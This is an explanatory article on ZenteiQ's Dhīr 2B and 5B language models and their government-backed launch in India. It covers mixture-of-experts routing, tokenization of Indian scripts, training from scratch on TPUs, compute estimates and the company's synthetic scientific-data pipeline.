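# Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B, ZenteiQ's small language models for science and coding

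## The release, the company and the terms needed to follow the rest

Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B are small language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply. ZenteiQ AiTech Innovations, a company in Bengaluru, built them, and the Indian government released them on 3 November 2026 under the IndiaAI Mission, its national programme for artificial intelligence. The names give the sizes: 2B and 5B stand for about two and five billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. EKA-1, which the Bengaluru company Soket released on the same day, has about 26 billion. Both Dhīr models can run on some phones with no internet connection. (Many reports drop the long vowel from Dhīr, and older ones often spell the company's name Zeinteiq.)

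### The launch and the licence

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), attended the launch with other officials and the leaders of both companies, according to Rediff's *IndiaAI Mission Boosts National Autonomy With New Indigenous AI Models* (2026). The two Dhīr models work in English and ten Indian languages, but they handle only text, so a user needs other software to give them photographs or speech.

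ZenteiQ licensed the models' weights, or parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI. This permissive licence lets anyone download the weights, alter them and sell products that contain them, provided they pass on the licence text and existing notices and mark the files they changed. ZenteiQ said it was also releasing technical documentation and evaluation tools, all through AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

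AIKosh is still fairly small. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models there in February 2026, and reported 26,000 total downloads by December 2025. The documentation was also incomplete at first, and ZenteiQ's product page still listed the full technical report as forthcoming on 4 November, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI models put language coverage and offline use in focus* (2026).

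Sources emphasise different uses for the models. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) describes them as tools for coding, mathematics, science and research. At the launch, Krishnan similarly named mathematics, coding, scientific research and cybersecurity. The official statement, as reported in IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), lists Dhīr's uses as document-grounded automation, knowledge retrieval, and services for citizens and businesses, across defence, government, industry and education. It highlights places with poor connections or sensitive data.

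"Document-grounded" means that an application gives the model a text, such as a maintenance manual, and the model answers from that text instead of from what it learned in training. This is consistent with ZenteiQ's product page, which, according to Makhana Mornings, lists factual recall without supporting material as a weakness and recommends authoritative references and human review wherever the answer has consequences. It is less clear that the coding-and-science description refers to Dhīr specifically, because the Hindustan Times summary and Krishnan's remarks also cover EKA-1, which Soket designed for mathematics and code. But the description does match what ZenteiQ's founder has long said he wants to build.

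### ZenteiQ and its founder

The founder and current chief executive is Sashikumaar Ganesan, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. He chaired its Department of Computational and Data Sciences from 2018 to 2024, and has been on leave since 2026 to work on ZenteiQ full time. On his IISc page, Ganesan traces the company's foundations to his research at the institute, but describes ZenteiQ as independent of IISc and directs all enquiries about its models to the company.

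Ganesan founded ZenteiQ in 2022 as an experiment in applying AI to higher education, and the company later turned to science and engineering, according to Ganguly in *Zeinteiq.ai gets ₹75 Cr boost under IndiaAI Mission*. By the autumn of 2025 it focused on thermal analysis, the study of how heat builds up and moves through a design, which engineers need when designing batteries, chips, aircraft and electric vehicles.

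Ganesan's field is numerical analysis, the mathematics of getting reliable numerical answers from equations that nobody can solve exactly. He uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, to illustrate what language models lack. He argues that a model that has read enough engineering text can discuss these equations fluently without solving them. A numerical solver, by contrast, divides the region of interest, such as the air around a wing, into many small elements. It replaces the equations with a large system of algebraic ones that link neighbouring elements, then computes velocity and pressure throughout the region. An engineer can compare those numbers with a measurement, or check that the calculation has not created or destroyed any mass.

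Much of his research combines neural networks with these older methods. In a physics-informed neural network, part of the training penalty measures how badly the network's output violates the governing equation, so the network can learn even where it has no known solutions to learn from. Ganesan's group develops a variant that enforces the equation as a weighted average over small patches, much as conventional finite element solvers do, instead of point by point. The group also trains networks to choose settings in these solvers that engineers would otherwise tune by hand. The solver still produces the answer, and its structure can still be analyzed mathematically.

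ZenteiQ says it aims to extend the idea from single equations to whole families of physical systems. Ganesan calls the result a scientific foundation model, meaning a large general model that would output physical quantities. Its makers would check those quantities against reference solutions and physical constraints. In The Mainstream's *Indian AI startups shift focus to deep tech and scientific innovation*, he described it more loosely as "fusing the reasoning of LLMs [large language models] with predictive capability". He classes the Dhīr family as scientific foundation models, with planned sizes of 2, 5, 9 and 35 billion parameters and a few trillion-parameter models to follow.

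The first two models in the family produce text. They might help an engineer by writing the code that sets up a solver or by working through the algebra beforehand, but being able to write text does not make a model able to compute a pressure field. The ambition on Ganesan's page is considerably broader than the uses in the official statement.

### How the IndiaAI Mission picks and pays its builders

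India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. It has seven "pillars", including shared computing, datasets, skills and start-up finance. The pillar relevant here is the IndiaAI Innovation Centre, which opened a call for proposals to build foundation models on 30 January 2025, according to PIB's *Government of India Expands AI Driven Skilling*. The mission's budget is ₹10,372 crore over five years, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees.

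The government chose 12 builders from more than 500 proposals, in two phases. Its National e-Governance Division (NeGD, 2025) says the early winners went through a "rigorous multi-stage expert evaluation", a phrase that doesn't specify the criteria. The government chose Sarvam AI first, in April 2025, and Soket, Gnani AI and Gan AI made up the rest of the first group.

ZenteiQ belongs to the second group. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced eight more builders on 18 September 2025, bringing the total to twelve, according to Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025). By then the government's preference had shifted towards small, specialised models. Vaishnaw said that models for the problems of one sector would be more useful and more in demand, and that the mission would prefer small models for fields such as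 materials science, manufacturing and health, though it would continue to back large general ones (Aryan, *Govt picks 8 more startups to build indigenous LLMs, sectoral SLMs*). A scientific model for engineers suited that preference well. The list has since grown to 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, according to Vaishnaw's written reply to Parliament, summarised in Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*.

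A chosen team mainly receives computing power. According to the official statement on Dhīr and EKA-1, the help included access to subsidised national computing infrastructure and support for ancillary research expenses. The infrastructure is a shared pool of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most developers use to train neural networks). In March 2026 the pool held 38,231 GPUs, which start-ups and academics could rent for around ₹65 per GPU per hour, according to NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

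Builders of foundation models may pay nothing for computing. Inc42 and Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* both cite an unnamed person close to the scheme, who said that the government covers 100 per cent of these builders' computing costs, against 40 per cent for other users. The remark dates from before ZenteiQ's selection, when there were only four builders, and the November statement describes the computing as "subsidised" without giving a rate. It would be reasonable to expect that ZenteiQ had the same terms as the first four, but the statement does not confirm this.

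ZenteiQ's own share was to be ₹75 crore (750 million rupees) in its first year, most of it for computing, according to Ganguly. This was a planned government allocation, so ZenteiQ's actual spending may have differed. The plan tied to this funding also changed. In September 2025 ZenteiQ intended to train a model of 8 billion parameters within 12 months, and the government was offering access to data centres with Nvidia GPUs. About thirteen and a half months later, the company released models of 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, which it had trained on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

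### Six terms

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the text "At sea level, water boils at 100 degrees", it might give 0.70 to "Celsius", 0.02 to "Fahrenheit" and almost nothing to "banana" (these numbers are invented). To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs.

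The *parameters* determine these probabilities. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b, and fitting a line to data means adjusting them until the line passes close to the points. A language model turns tokens into lists of numbers and puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions. It has billions of parameters, but fitting them follows the same principle.

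Most of the fitting happens in *pre-training*, the first and largest stage, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and predicts each next token in turn. The training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "Celsius" 0.70, the penalty is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. Had it given only 0.05, the penalty would be about 3.0. Over a text of N tokens the program tries to make the average as small as it can:

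L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

After each batch of text, training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss L. The model learns facts and grammar through these shifts, without anyone entering them by hand. It learns the boiling point of water, for example, because that fact makes the next token easier to predict, and it is likely to retain rare facts less reliably than common ones. ZenteiQ pre-trained Dhīr from scratch, meaning it did not start from the parameters of someone else's model.

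A model fresh from pre-training, called a "base model", can continue text well but is a poor assistant. If asked for the boiling point of ethanol, it may respond with another exam question, since exam questions often come in lists. *Post-training* is the later work that makes the model useful. Developers show it many examples of instructions with good responses, and often have it attempt tasks with checkable answers, such as sums or short programs, and reward the attempts that succeed. A base model and its post-trained version can therefore score very differently, so a reader of any results table needs to know which of the two the developer tested.

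*Open weights* means that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machine. Rediff calls Dhīr "open-source", a term that is used more loosely, though many people reserve it for releases that also include the training code and enough information about the data for others to repeat the training. According to webindia123, ZenteiQ's announcement covers weights, documentation and evaluation tools. These would let an outsider run, adapt and test Dhīr, but not retrain it from scratch.

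A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. A mathematics benchmark might hold a thousand problems with known answers, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. Scores depend on conditions such as the language of the questions and whether the model gets one attempt at each problem or several. According to Makhana Mornings, ZenteiQ's evaluation of how well Dhīr follows instructions covers only English, so a good score is no evidence of how well it follows instructions in any of the ten Indian languages.

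## The mixture-of-experts design and the handling of Indian scripts

Both Dhīr models are *mixtures of experts*, according to ANI's launch report on webindia123. In this design, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, so a model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them on each token. Developers mostly choose the design for much larger models, and its benefits are narrower at two billion parameters.

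### One token through one layer

A language model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer receives a token as a list of numbers, x, usually a thousand or more long. In most current models, a layer has two parts. *Attention* updates the list with information from earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. A *feed-forward network*, which usually holds most of the layer's parameters, then processes each token's list separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with several networks, called experts, and a small *router* that chooses among them.

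The router holds one list of numbers for each expert. It multiplies that list by x, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get the expert's score, sᵢ. It keeps the k highest scores, and the other experts do no work on this token. It then turns the k scores into weights, and the layer's output y is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

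Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. A common choice is gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the chosen experts, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

Suppose a layer has eight experts and k = 2, and the router gives a token the scores 0.3, 2.1, −0.8, 0.5, 1.4, −1.2, 0.0 and 0.9. Experts 2 and 5 have the highest. Since exp(2.1) is about 8.17 and exp(1.4) about 4.06, expert 2 gets a weight of 8.17 / (8.17 + 4.06) = 0.668, and expert 5 gets the remaining 0.332. If the experts' outputs were only two numbers long, say (1, −2) from expert 2 and (4, 1) from expert 5, the layer would produce

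0.668 × (1, −2) + 0.332 × (4, 1) ≈ (2.0, −1.0)

The router scores each token separately, so the next token may go to different experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router, so a token can also go to different experts in each layer.

Some models weight the scores differently. Arcee's Trinity models use "sigmoid routing", according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A sigmoid converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. In the example, 2.1 would become 0.89 and 1.4 would become 0.80. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights would be 0.53 and 0.47, much closer together than before.

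The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects. The experts and the router start from random numbers, and training adjusts them together to lower the loss. The resulting division of labour need not match subjects such as chemistry or languages such as Tamil, so Dhīr may not contain one expert for physics and another for code.

### Total and active parameters

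The parameters that a model uses on one token are its *active parameters*. Suppose that attention and the other shared parts hold S parameters, and that each of N experts holds e, added up over all the layers. Then:

total = S + N × e

active = S + k × e

In an invented example with S = 0.4 billion, e = 0.2 billion and two of eight experts chosen, the model has 2.0 billion parameters in total and 0.8 billion active. (These are not Dhīr's figures.) Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so this model needs about 1.6 billion operations per token. A *dense* model of the same size, which uses every parameter on every token, would need about 4 billion. A device that generates text for a single user also has to fetch the active parameters from memory for each token. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, and a low active count reduces that time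 too.

The memory requirement doesn't fall in the same way, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts. If routing in the example were random and even, each expert would go unused for a given token with probability 3/4, and for twenty tokens in a row with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. The layer would therefore use nearly all of its experts within a sentence or two. Software that left some of them on disk would keep stopping to fetch them, so the whole model is usually loaded into memory.

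*Sutra-1.3B*, by Abhisingh-18, describes a hobby-sized mixture-of-experts model that shows both effects. It has 1.32 billion parameters, of which 0.28 billion are active. The weights take 5.3 GB, the space needed to store all 1.32 billion parameters at 32 bits each. Yet the model generates about ten tokens per second on two CPU cores, which the developer attributes to the low active count.

Zyphra's *ZAYA* page makes a stronger claim for the design. The ZAYA1 model has 8.3 billion parameters, 760 million of them active, and Zyphra says it responds as fast as a dense model with 800 million parameters while matching the quality of one with 12 billion. The quality claim is the company's own, and the comparison with the 800-million model leaves out memory. At 16 bits per parameter, ZAYA1 needs 16.6 GB and the smaller dense model needs 1.6 GB. The extra memory may be acceptable on a server with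 plenty to spare, but it is a bigger drawback on a phone.

### When a few experts get most of the tokens

Routing can fail early in training. Suppose experts 2 and 5 start out slightly better than the rest. The router learns to send them more tokens. A token mainly trains the experts that processed it, so these two improve fastest, and the router sends them even more. If this continues, the other six experts take up memory and contribute almost nothing. The imbalance also slows training when developers spread the experts over many chips, because the chips with little to do must wait for the busy ones.

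One long-standing remedy adds a second penalty, the *auxiliary loss*, to the loss that measures next-token prediction:

auxiliary loss = α × N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of routing choices that went to expert i in a batch of text, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave that expert, and α is a small constant. When eight experts are used evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/8, and the expression after α comes to 8 × 8 × 1/64 = 1. If two experts shared all the tokens equally, it would be 8 × 2 × 1/4 = 4. Training can lower this penalty by spreading the tokens out. Choosing α is difficult because too large a value pushes tokens towards badly suited experts to even out the load, while too small a value may not prevent the collapse.

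A newer method balances the experts without changing the loss. The training program adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, but only when picking the top k. After each batch, it lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones. In the example, if expert 2 were overused and its bias fell to −1.3, its selection score would drop from 2.1 to 0.8. That is below expert 8's 0.9, so the token would go to experts 5 and 8. The weights gᵢ would still come from the original scores. Soket AI balanced the experts in EKA-1 without an auxiliary loss, according to its *EKA-1 Technical Report*.

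Some developers also cap the number of tokens each expert can take from a batch. Surplus tokens skip the expert, which keeps the chips synchronized but means those tokens miss some processing.

### Dhīr's configuration and what "2B" counts

The launch reports give few details of Dhīr's design. Besides the names and the mixture-of-experts label, they include only one file size and Ganesan's comment to IANS about a "lightweight architecture" for phones, which could describe many designs. They don't give either model's number of active parameters, experts or layers, its type of attention, or its context length (the most tokens it can handle at once). Anyone who downloads the weights should be able to work out most of these details from the files, since software needs them to run the model.

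Other developers publish such figures, including some in the same government programme. On AIKosh, BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* card lists 17 billion parameters, 2.4 billion active, 64 experts and a context length of 4,096 tokens. The largest version of Chariot-1, another IndiaAI Mission model, has 10.7 billion parameters with 4 billion active, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). The Chinese group OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B for phones and PCs in December, according to WATTBA's *Open AI-model laat een slimme assistent taken uitvoeren op je eigen telefoon* (2026). Its name indicates about 15 billion parameters, with 2.5 billion active.

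| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutra-1.3B | 1.32 | 0.28 | 21% |
| Trinity Nano | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| ZAYA1 | 8.3 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Chariot-1, largest version | 10.7 | 4 | 37% |
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15 | 2.5 | 17% |
| Param2 | 17 | 2.4 | 14% |
| EKA-1 | 26.3 | 3.6 | 14% |

The share of parameters that are active ranges from 9 to 37 per cent, too wide a range for estimating Dhīr's. But it does help in working out whether the "2B" in Dhīr 2B counts all the parameters or only the active ones.

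ZenteiQ lists a four-bit version of Dhīr 2B at 1.21 GB, according to Makhana Mornings. "Four-bit" refers to quantization, which saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model file's size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. This formula matches the figures for another mixture-of-experts model, *Majorana 1*. Syzygy Research's page for that model lists 26.07 billion parameters at an average of 1.716 bits, which gives the reported size of 5.59 GB. The file has to hold all the experts, so its size reflects the total number of parameters.

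For Dhīr 2B, 1.21 billion bytes are 9.68 billion bits. At exactly four bits each, that is room for 2.42 billion parameters. The real number is probably lower, because four-bit formats also store scaling factors that convert the small integers back into ordinary numbers. A typical format adds one 16-bit factor for every 32 parameters, or half a bit per parameter. At 4.5 bits each, the file would hold about 2.15 billion. (If "GB" here means 2³⁰ bytes, as it does in some software, the two figures rise to 2.60 and 2.31 billion.)

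"2B" therefore fits the total parameter count well. If it were the active count, Dhīr 2B would use at least three-quarters of its parameters on every token, about twice the highest share in the table, and would lose most of the benefit of having experts. Names such as MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B also put the total first and mark the active count with an "A". "5B" is presumably also the total, but there is no reported file size to check it against.

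### An unusual size for the design

Dhīr 2B is unusually small, with about two billion parameters in total. Dhīr 5B is close in size to Trinity Nano. MiniCPM5, which OpenBMB also offers for phones, has about seven times as many parameters as Dhīr 2B. Storing MiniCPM5's parameters at four bits each would take about 7.5 GB.

A mixture of experts lets a developer make a model more capable without making it slower, by adding experts that take up memory but add little computation. This usually makes sense because memory is easier to provide than computation, but it makes less sense on a phone, where memory is often the tighter limit. A phone with room for Dhīr 2B also has room for a dense model of the same size. Trained on the same text, the dense model would usually be somewhat more accurate, because it applies all of its parameters to every token. ZenteiQ most likely gains speed and battery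 life, by an amount that depends on how many parameters are active for each token.

A larger model gives its designers more freedom, as EKA-1 shows. Its routers choose 6 of 128 experts, which allows about 5.4 billion combinations in each layer, compared with 28 for two experts out of eight. To make so many experts practical, Soket AI has them work on a compressed list of numbers half as long as the token's full one. The model also uses attention in only 6 of its 52 layers. Ordinary attention stores numbers for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. EKA-1 relies mostly on Mamba-2 layers, whose stored state stays the same size however long the text gets, so it needs only about 0.26 GiB of working memory for a text of 64,000 tokens. Mamba-2 layers would also suit a small model that has to answer questions from long manuals offline, but the launch reports don't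 indicate whether ZenteiQ used them.

### How tokenizers split Indian scripts

A *tokenizer*, the software that cuts text into tokens, uses a fixed vocabulary that developers build before pre-training. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this many thousands of times. In English text, "t" and "h" join early, then "th" and "e", and most common words end up as single tokens. A language that is rare in the sample gets few joins, so its words stay split into fragments.

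The standard text encoding, UTF-8, adds to the problem because it stores an English letter in one byte but a Devanagari, Tamil or Kannada character in three. The Hindi word for science, विज्ञान (vijñān), has seven characters, as "science" does, but takes up 21 bytes instead of 7. So does its Kannada counterpart, ವಿಜ್ಞಾನ. Some of these characters are vowel signs that attach to a consonant, and one, the virama (्), removes a vowel so that ज and ञ fuse into ज्ञ. A tokenizer built mostly on English may split this cluster, or even the three bytes of a single character, into pieces that mean nothing by themselves. With enough Hindi in the sample, the whole word could be one token.

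Tamil and Kannada also build long words by adding endings. The Tamil வீடுகளில் (vīṭukaḷil, "in the houses") consists of the word for "house", a plural ending and an ending that means "in". No vocabulary can hold every such combination, so a good tokenizer for these languages needs separate pieces for common stems and endings.

Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* announcement reports that existing multilingual models often needed 4 to 8 tokens per word in Indian scripts, compared with 1.4 in English. Sarvam-1 is an older two-billion-parameter model that, like Dhīr, covers English and ten Indian languages. Its tokenizer lowered the figure for Indian scripts to between 1.4 and 2.1.

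Waiting time rises in proportion to these ratios, since the model runs once for every token it writes. At ten tokens per second, the speed of Sutra-1.3B on two processor cores, a 150-word answer in English takes 21 seconds. An answer of the same length takes 90 seconds at six tokens per word and about 32 at 2.1. Anyone renting computing power pays for the extra tokens in the same proportion. Less text also fits in the context. Param2's 4,096 tokens hold about 2,900 words of English but only about 680 words at six tokens each, which matters a good deal if the model has to answer from a document.

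Counting tokens per word somewhat exaggerates the penalty for languages like Tamil, in which one word can express what takes three in English. It is fairer to compare tokenizers on the same text, as Soket AI did. On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, EKA-1's tokenizer produced 69 per cent fewer tokens than that of Qwen3, a Chinese model. Its advantage over Sarvam-105B, a larger Indian model, was only 5 per cent. Soket AI chose this tokenizer from more than 200 candidates, and it came within about 3 per cent of the best on English and 5 per cent on code. By the company's own measurements, then, a tokenizer can handle Indian scripts well without giving up much on programming languages, which is encouraging for a model like Dhīr.

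*The Art of Breaking Words* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, lists Sarvam alongside Llama, Gemma 3 and Qwen among the models that often do poorly on Indian languages because their vocabularies centre on the Latin alphabet. This is hard to reconcile with Sarvam AI's figures, although tokens per word and overall performance are different measures. The study also describes a problem that better coverage of native scripts would not solve. Government documents and books use those scripts, but people increasingly write informally in Latin letters and mix languages. Someone might type "vigyan" for विज्ञान, and the tokenizer would need to handle both.

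Covering Indian scripts well takes a large vocabulary, which uses a larger share of a small model's parameters. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and each list is as long as the list x that passes through the model's layers. EKA-1 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If each list had 2,048 numbers (a length chosen only for illustration), the table would hold 524 million parameters. That would be 2 per cent of EKA-1's total but 24 per cent of a model with 2.15 billion parameters, and many models need a second table of the same size to turn their final numbers back into tokens. A smaller vocabulary would leave more parameters for the experts but would split Indian words into more pieces.

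The launch reports give neither Dhīr's vocabulary size nor its tokens per word, so it is unclear how ZenteiQ made this trade-off. An outsider could measure tokens per word by running translations of one passage through the tokenizer and counting the tokens in each language. This doesn't require powerful hardware, because the tokenizer runs without the model.

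## Training from scratch on Google's chips

ZenteiQ trained both Dhīr models from scratch on Google Cloud TPUs, according to ANI's launch report on webindia123. Public sources give few other details about the training. They include more about how the company produces scientific training text, but only for two larger models that it is still preparing.

### What "from scratch" claims

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters. At first it gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability, so its predictions are useless. Anything it later does well comes from the developer's own training.

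A developer can spend less by starting from someone else's finished model. Bharat Tiny LLM v2, a Hindi model with 1.5 billion parameters, builds on the Chinese model Qwen2.5-1.5B, according to *Bharat Tiny LLM v2*, a summary on the model-hosting site Featherless. Its developer added 300 Devanagari tokens to the tokenizer's vocabulary, which reduced the number of tokens in Hindi text by about a third, and trained the model further. The model's English and general knowledge presumably come mostly from Qwen. Training from scratch gives a developer control over the tokenizer, the design and the mix of languages, but the developer has to pay for all of the pre-training.

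The claim of training from scratch covers only the parameters. A model trained from scratch can still use a published design and another company's training software. It can also learn from text that other companies' models wrote, and so pick up some of their knowledge and mistakes without copying any of their parameters. This could apply to ZenteiQ, which uses language models to write some of its training data.

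How well an outsider can check the claim of training from scratch depends on what the developer publishes. The start of a training log is useful because an untrained model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of about 1/V, which makes its loss about ln V. For a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of EKA-1's, that is 12.5. A run that starts from a finished model would begin much lower, perhaps at 2 or 3 on ordinary text. A developer could invent a log, but it is harder to invent a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, because an outsider can run each one and compare its performance with the log.

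Comparing Dhīr's final weights with those of older models is a weaker test. Further training usually changes most parameters only slightly, so a derived model's weights tend to resemble the original's closely, while models trained from separate random starts show no such resemblance. Some developers build a mixture of experts by copying a dense model's feed-forward network several times and then training the copies, which would leave the experts resembling each other and their source. Anyone who downloads Dhīr could check for both kinds of resemblance. A close match with an older model would be strong evidence against the claim that Dhīr was trained from scratch, but finding no match would not prove the claim, since the source could be unpublished or long retraining could have hidden the resemblance.

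The most thorough check is to repeat the training. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team did this with a seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team repeated the main pre-training stage and a shorter second stage on TPUs, and found that the new model matched the original in training loss and on held-out measures, which use material kept out of the training data. The team could do this because Ai2 had published the data, code, configurations, checkpoints, logs and evaluations.

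Dhīr's release does not allow this, but a technical report would at least document the main facts. JetBrains published one with Mellum2, a 12-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that it also trained from scratch and released under Apache 2.0, according to JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026). Web, news and preprint searches in early December found no copy of ZenteiQ's promised report, though the company may have posted one on its own site or on AIKosh. No source disputes that ZenteiQ trained Dhīr from scratch, but for now the company's own statements are the only evidence.

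### The chips and the missing figures

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. A TPU does this with a grid of small units that multiply, add and pass their results directly to neighbouring units, so the chip reads and writes memory less often. GPUs do the same work with more general-purpose circuits.

Training on TPUs doesn't tie a model to them, because the finished weights are numbers that other chips can use. ZenteiQ's chief executive, Sashikumaar Ganesan, told IANS that the Dhīr models can run on both GPUs and TPUs. The choice of chip probably has little effect on quality. Google's TPU version of Olmo 3 matched the original, which Ai2 had trained on GPUs with different software.

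It isn't clear whether the government's computing subsidy paid for ZenteiQ's TPU time.

The launch reports don't give the number of chips, the length of the training runs, the number of tokens or the sources of the text for Dhīr, though ANI gives a token count of 7.5 trillion for EKA-1. ZenteiQ joined the IndiaAI Mission in September 2025, so any training on the mission's computing must have taken place in the thirteen and a half months before the release. The launch coverage also doesn't describe any examples or rewards that ZenteiQ used in post-training.

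A small company can train a model of this size on TPUs. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how an open research project trained a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 6.4 trillion tokens. The project had one full-time research engineer and occasional help from a few PhD students. Some of its chips were "preemptible", meaning that the cloud provider could take them back at short notice. Partway through, the engineer had to change the architecture and rebuild the optimizer state, the running statistics used to calculate how far to move each parameter. The finished base model beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. Google published the story partly to promote its chips, but it includes the kind of detail about tokens, hardware and setbacks that is missing for Dhīr.

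### Estimating the computation

A common rule estimates the arithmetic in a training run from two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each active parameter on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, as it does when the finished model runs. The training program then works backwards through the layers. At each layer, it calculates how the loss would change with the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before, and with the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. These two calculations each take about two more operations per parameter. The rule leaves out the part of the work in attention that grows with the length of the text.

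Neither figure is available for Dhīr, but Trinity Nano can serve as an illustration because its total of six billion parameters is close to Dhīr 5B's. It has one billion active parameters, and Arcee trained it on 10 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. The estimate is

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²² operations

Dhīr 5B's total could be several times higher or lower, depending on its active parameters and the amount of text. The same rule gives these estimates for other models:

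| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 1 | 10 | 6 × 10²² |
| EKA-1 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Mini | 3 | 10 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 | 6.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Trinity Large | 13 | 17 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, but training it took only about as much computation as training Marin 32B, a dense model less than a tenth of its size. A mixture of experts therefore saves computation in training as well as in use.

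To convert operations into time, suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and training uses half of that capacity. (These are round numbers for illustration. Amirkhanyan and colleagues reached up to 57.4 per cent in the Olmo 3 runs.) Each chip then completes 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the Trinity Nano example takes 1.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, or about 1,390 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in about 33 hours if nothing went wrong. A real project needs considerably more time for trial runs, failures and post-training, as well as work to prepare the text.

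### How ZenteiQ produces scientific training text

Preparing that text had become a serious constraint for ZenteiQ, according to Sugue (2026), in *ZenteiQ boosts inference throughput with Google Gateway*. The company's pre-training relies on large amounts of "reasoning data", text that works through a problem step by step. ZenteiQ takes this data from scientific literature and simulation datasets, and also uses language models to write synthetic examples.

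The process starts with *seed documents*, scientific texts that supply the subject matter, and *taxonomies*, organised lists of the topics to cover. Small programs called workers fetch both from Google's cloud storage and expand them into batches of multi-step prompts. To take an invented example, a passage on heat conduction might lead to a problem asking how much heat passes through each square metre of a wall that is 0.2 metres thick and has a conductivity of 0.8 watts per metre per kelvin, with 20 °C on one side and 5 °C on the other.

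Language models then write *candidate reasoning traces*, which are attempted solutions with their steps. A correct trace would state that the heat flow equals the conductivity times the temperature difference, divided by the thickness:

0.8 × (20 − 5) / 0.2 = 60 watts per square metre

Another trace might mistakenly multiply by the thickness and get 2.4. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so its attempts at one problem can differ. The pipeline scores them to separate good from bad. The responses also go through guardrail checks, which Sugue doesn't describe, but the term usually refers to filters for unsafe or otherwise unsuitable content. The datasets that pass go into pre-training jobs in MaxText, Google's open-source software for training language models across many chips. ZenteiQ may well have used MaxText for Dhīr too, although no source confirms this.

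The value of the result depends heavily on the scoring, because the model learns to imitate every trace that survives it. A scorer that checked only the final number would accept a trace that reached 60 through two errors that cancelled out. Physics allows better tests than many subjects, since a program can check that the units agree or that energy is conserved, or compare the answer with a numerical solver's. Sugue doesn't specify which tests ZenteiQ uses. The company plans to use its new routing system for automated evaluation with solvers, so solvers may not yet play a large part in the scoring.

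Sugue also doesn't name the models that write the traces, so some of them may come from other developers.

### Uneven queues and repeated work

ZenteiQ has a fixed allocation of computing. Chips used to write and check traces were unavailable for pre-training, and when the data was late, the chips reserved for pre-training sat idle.

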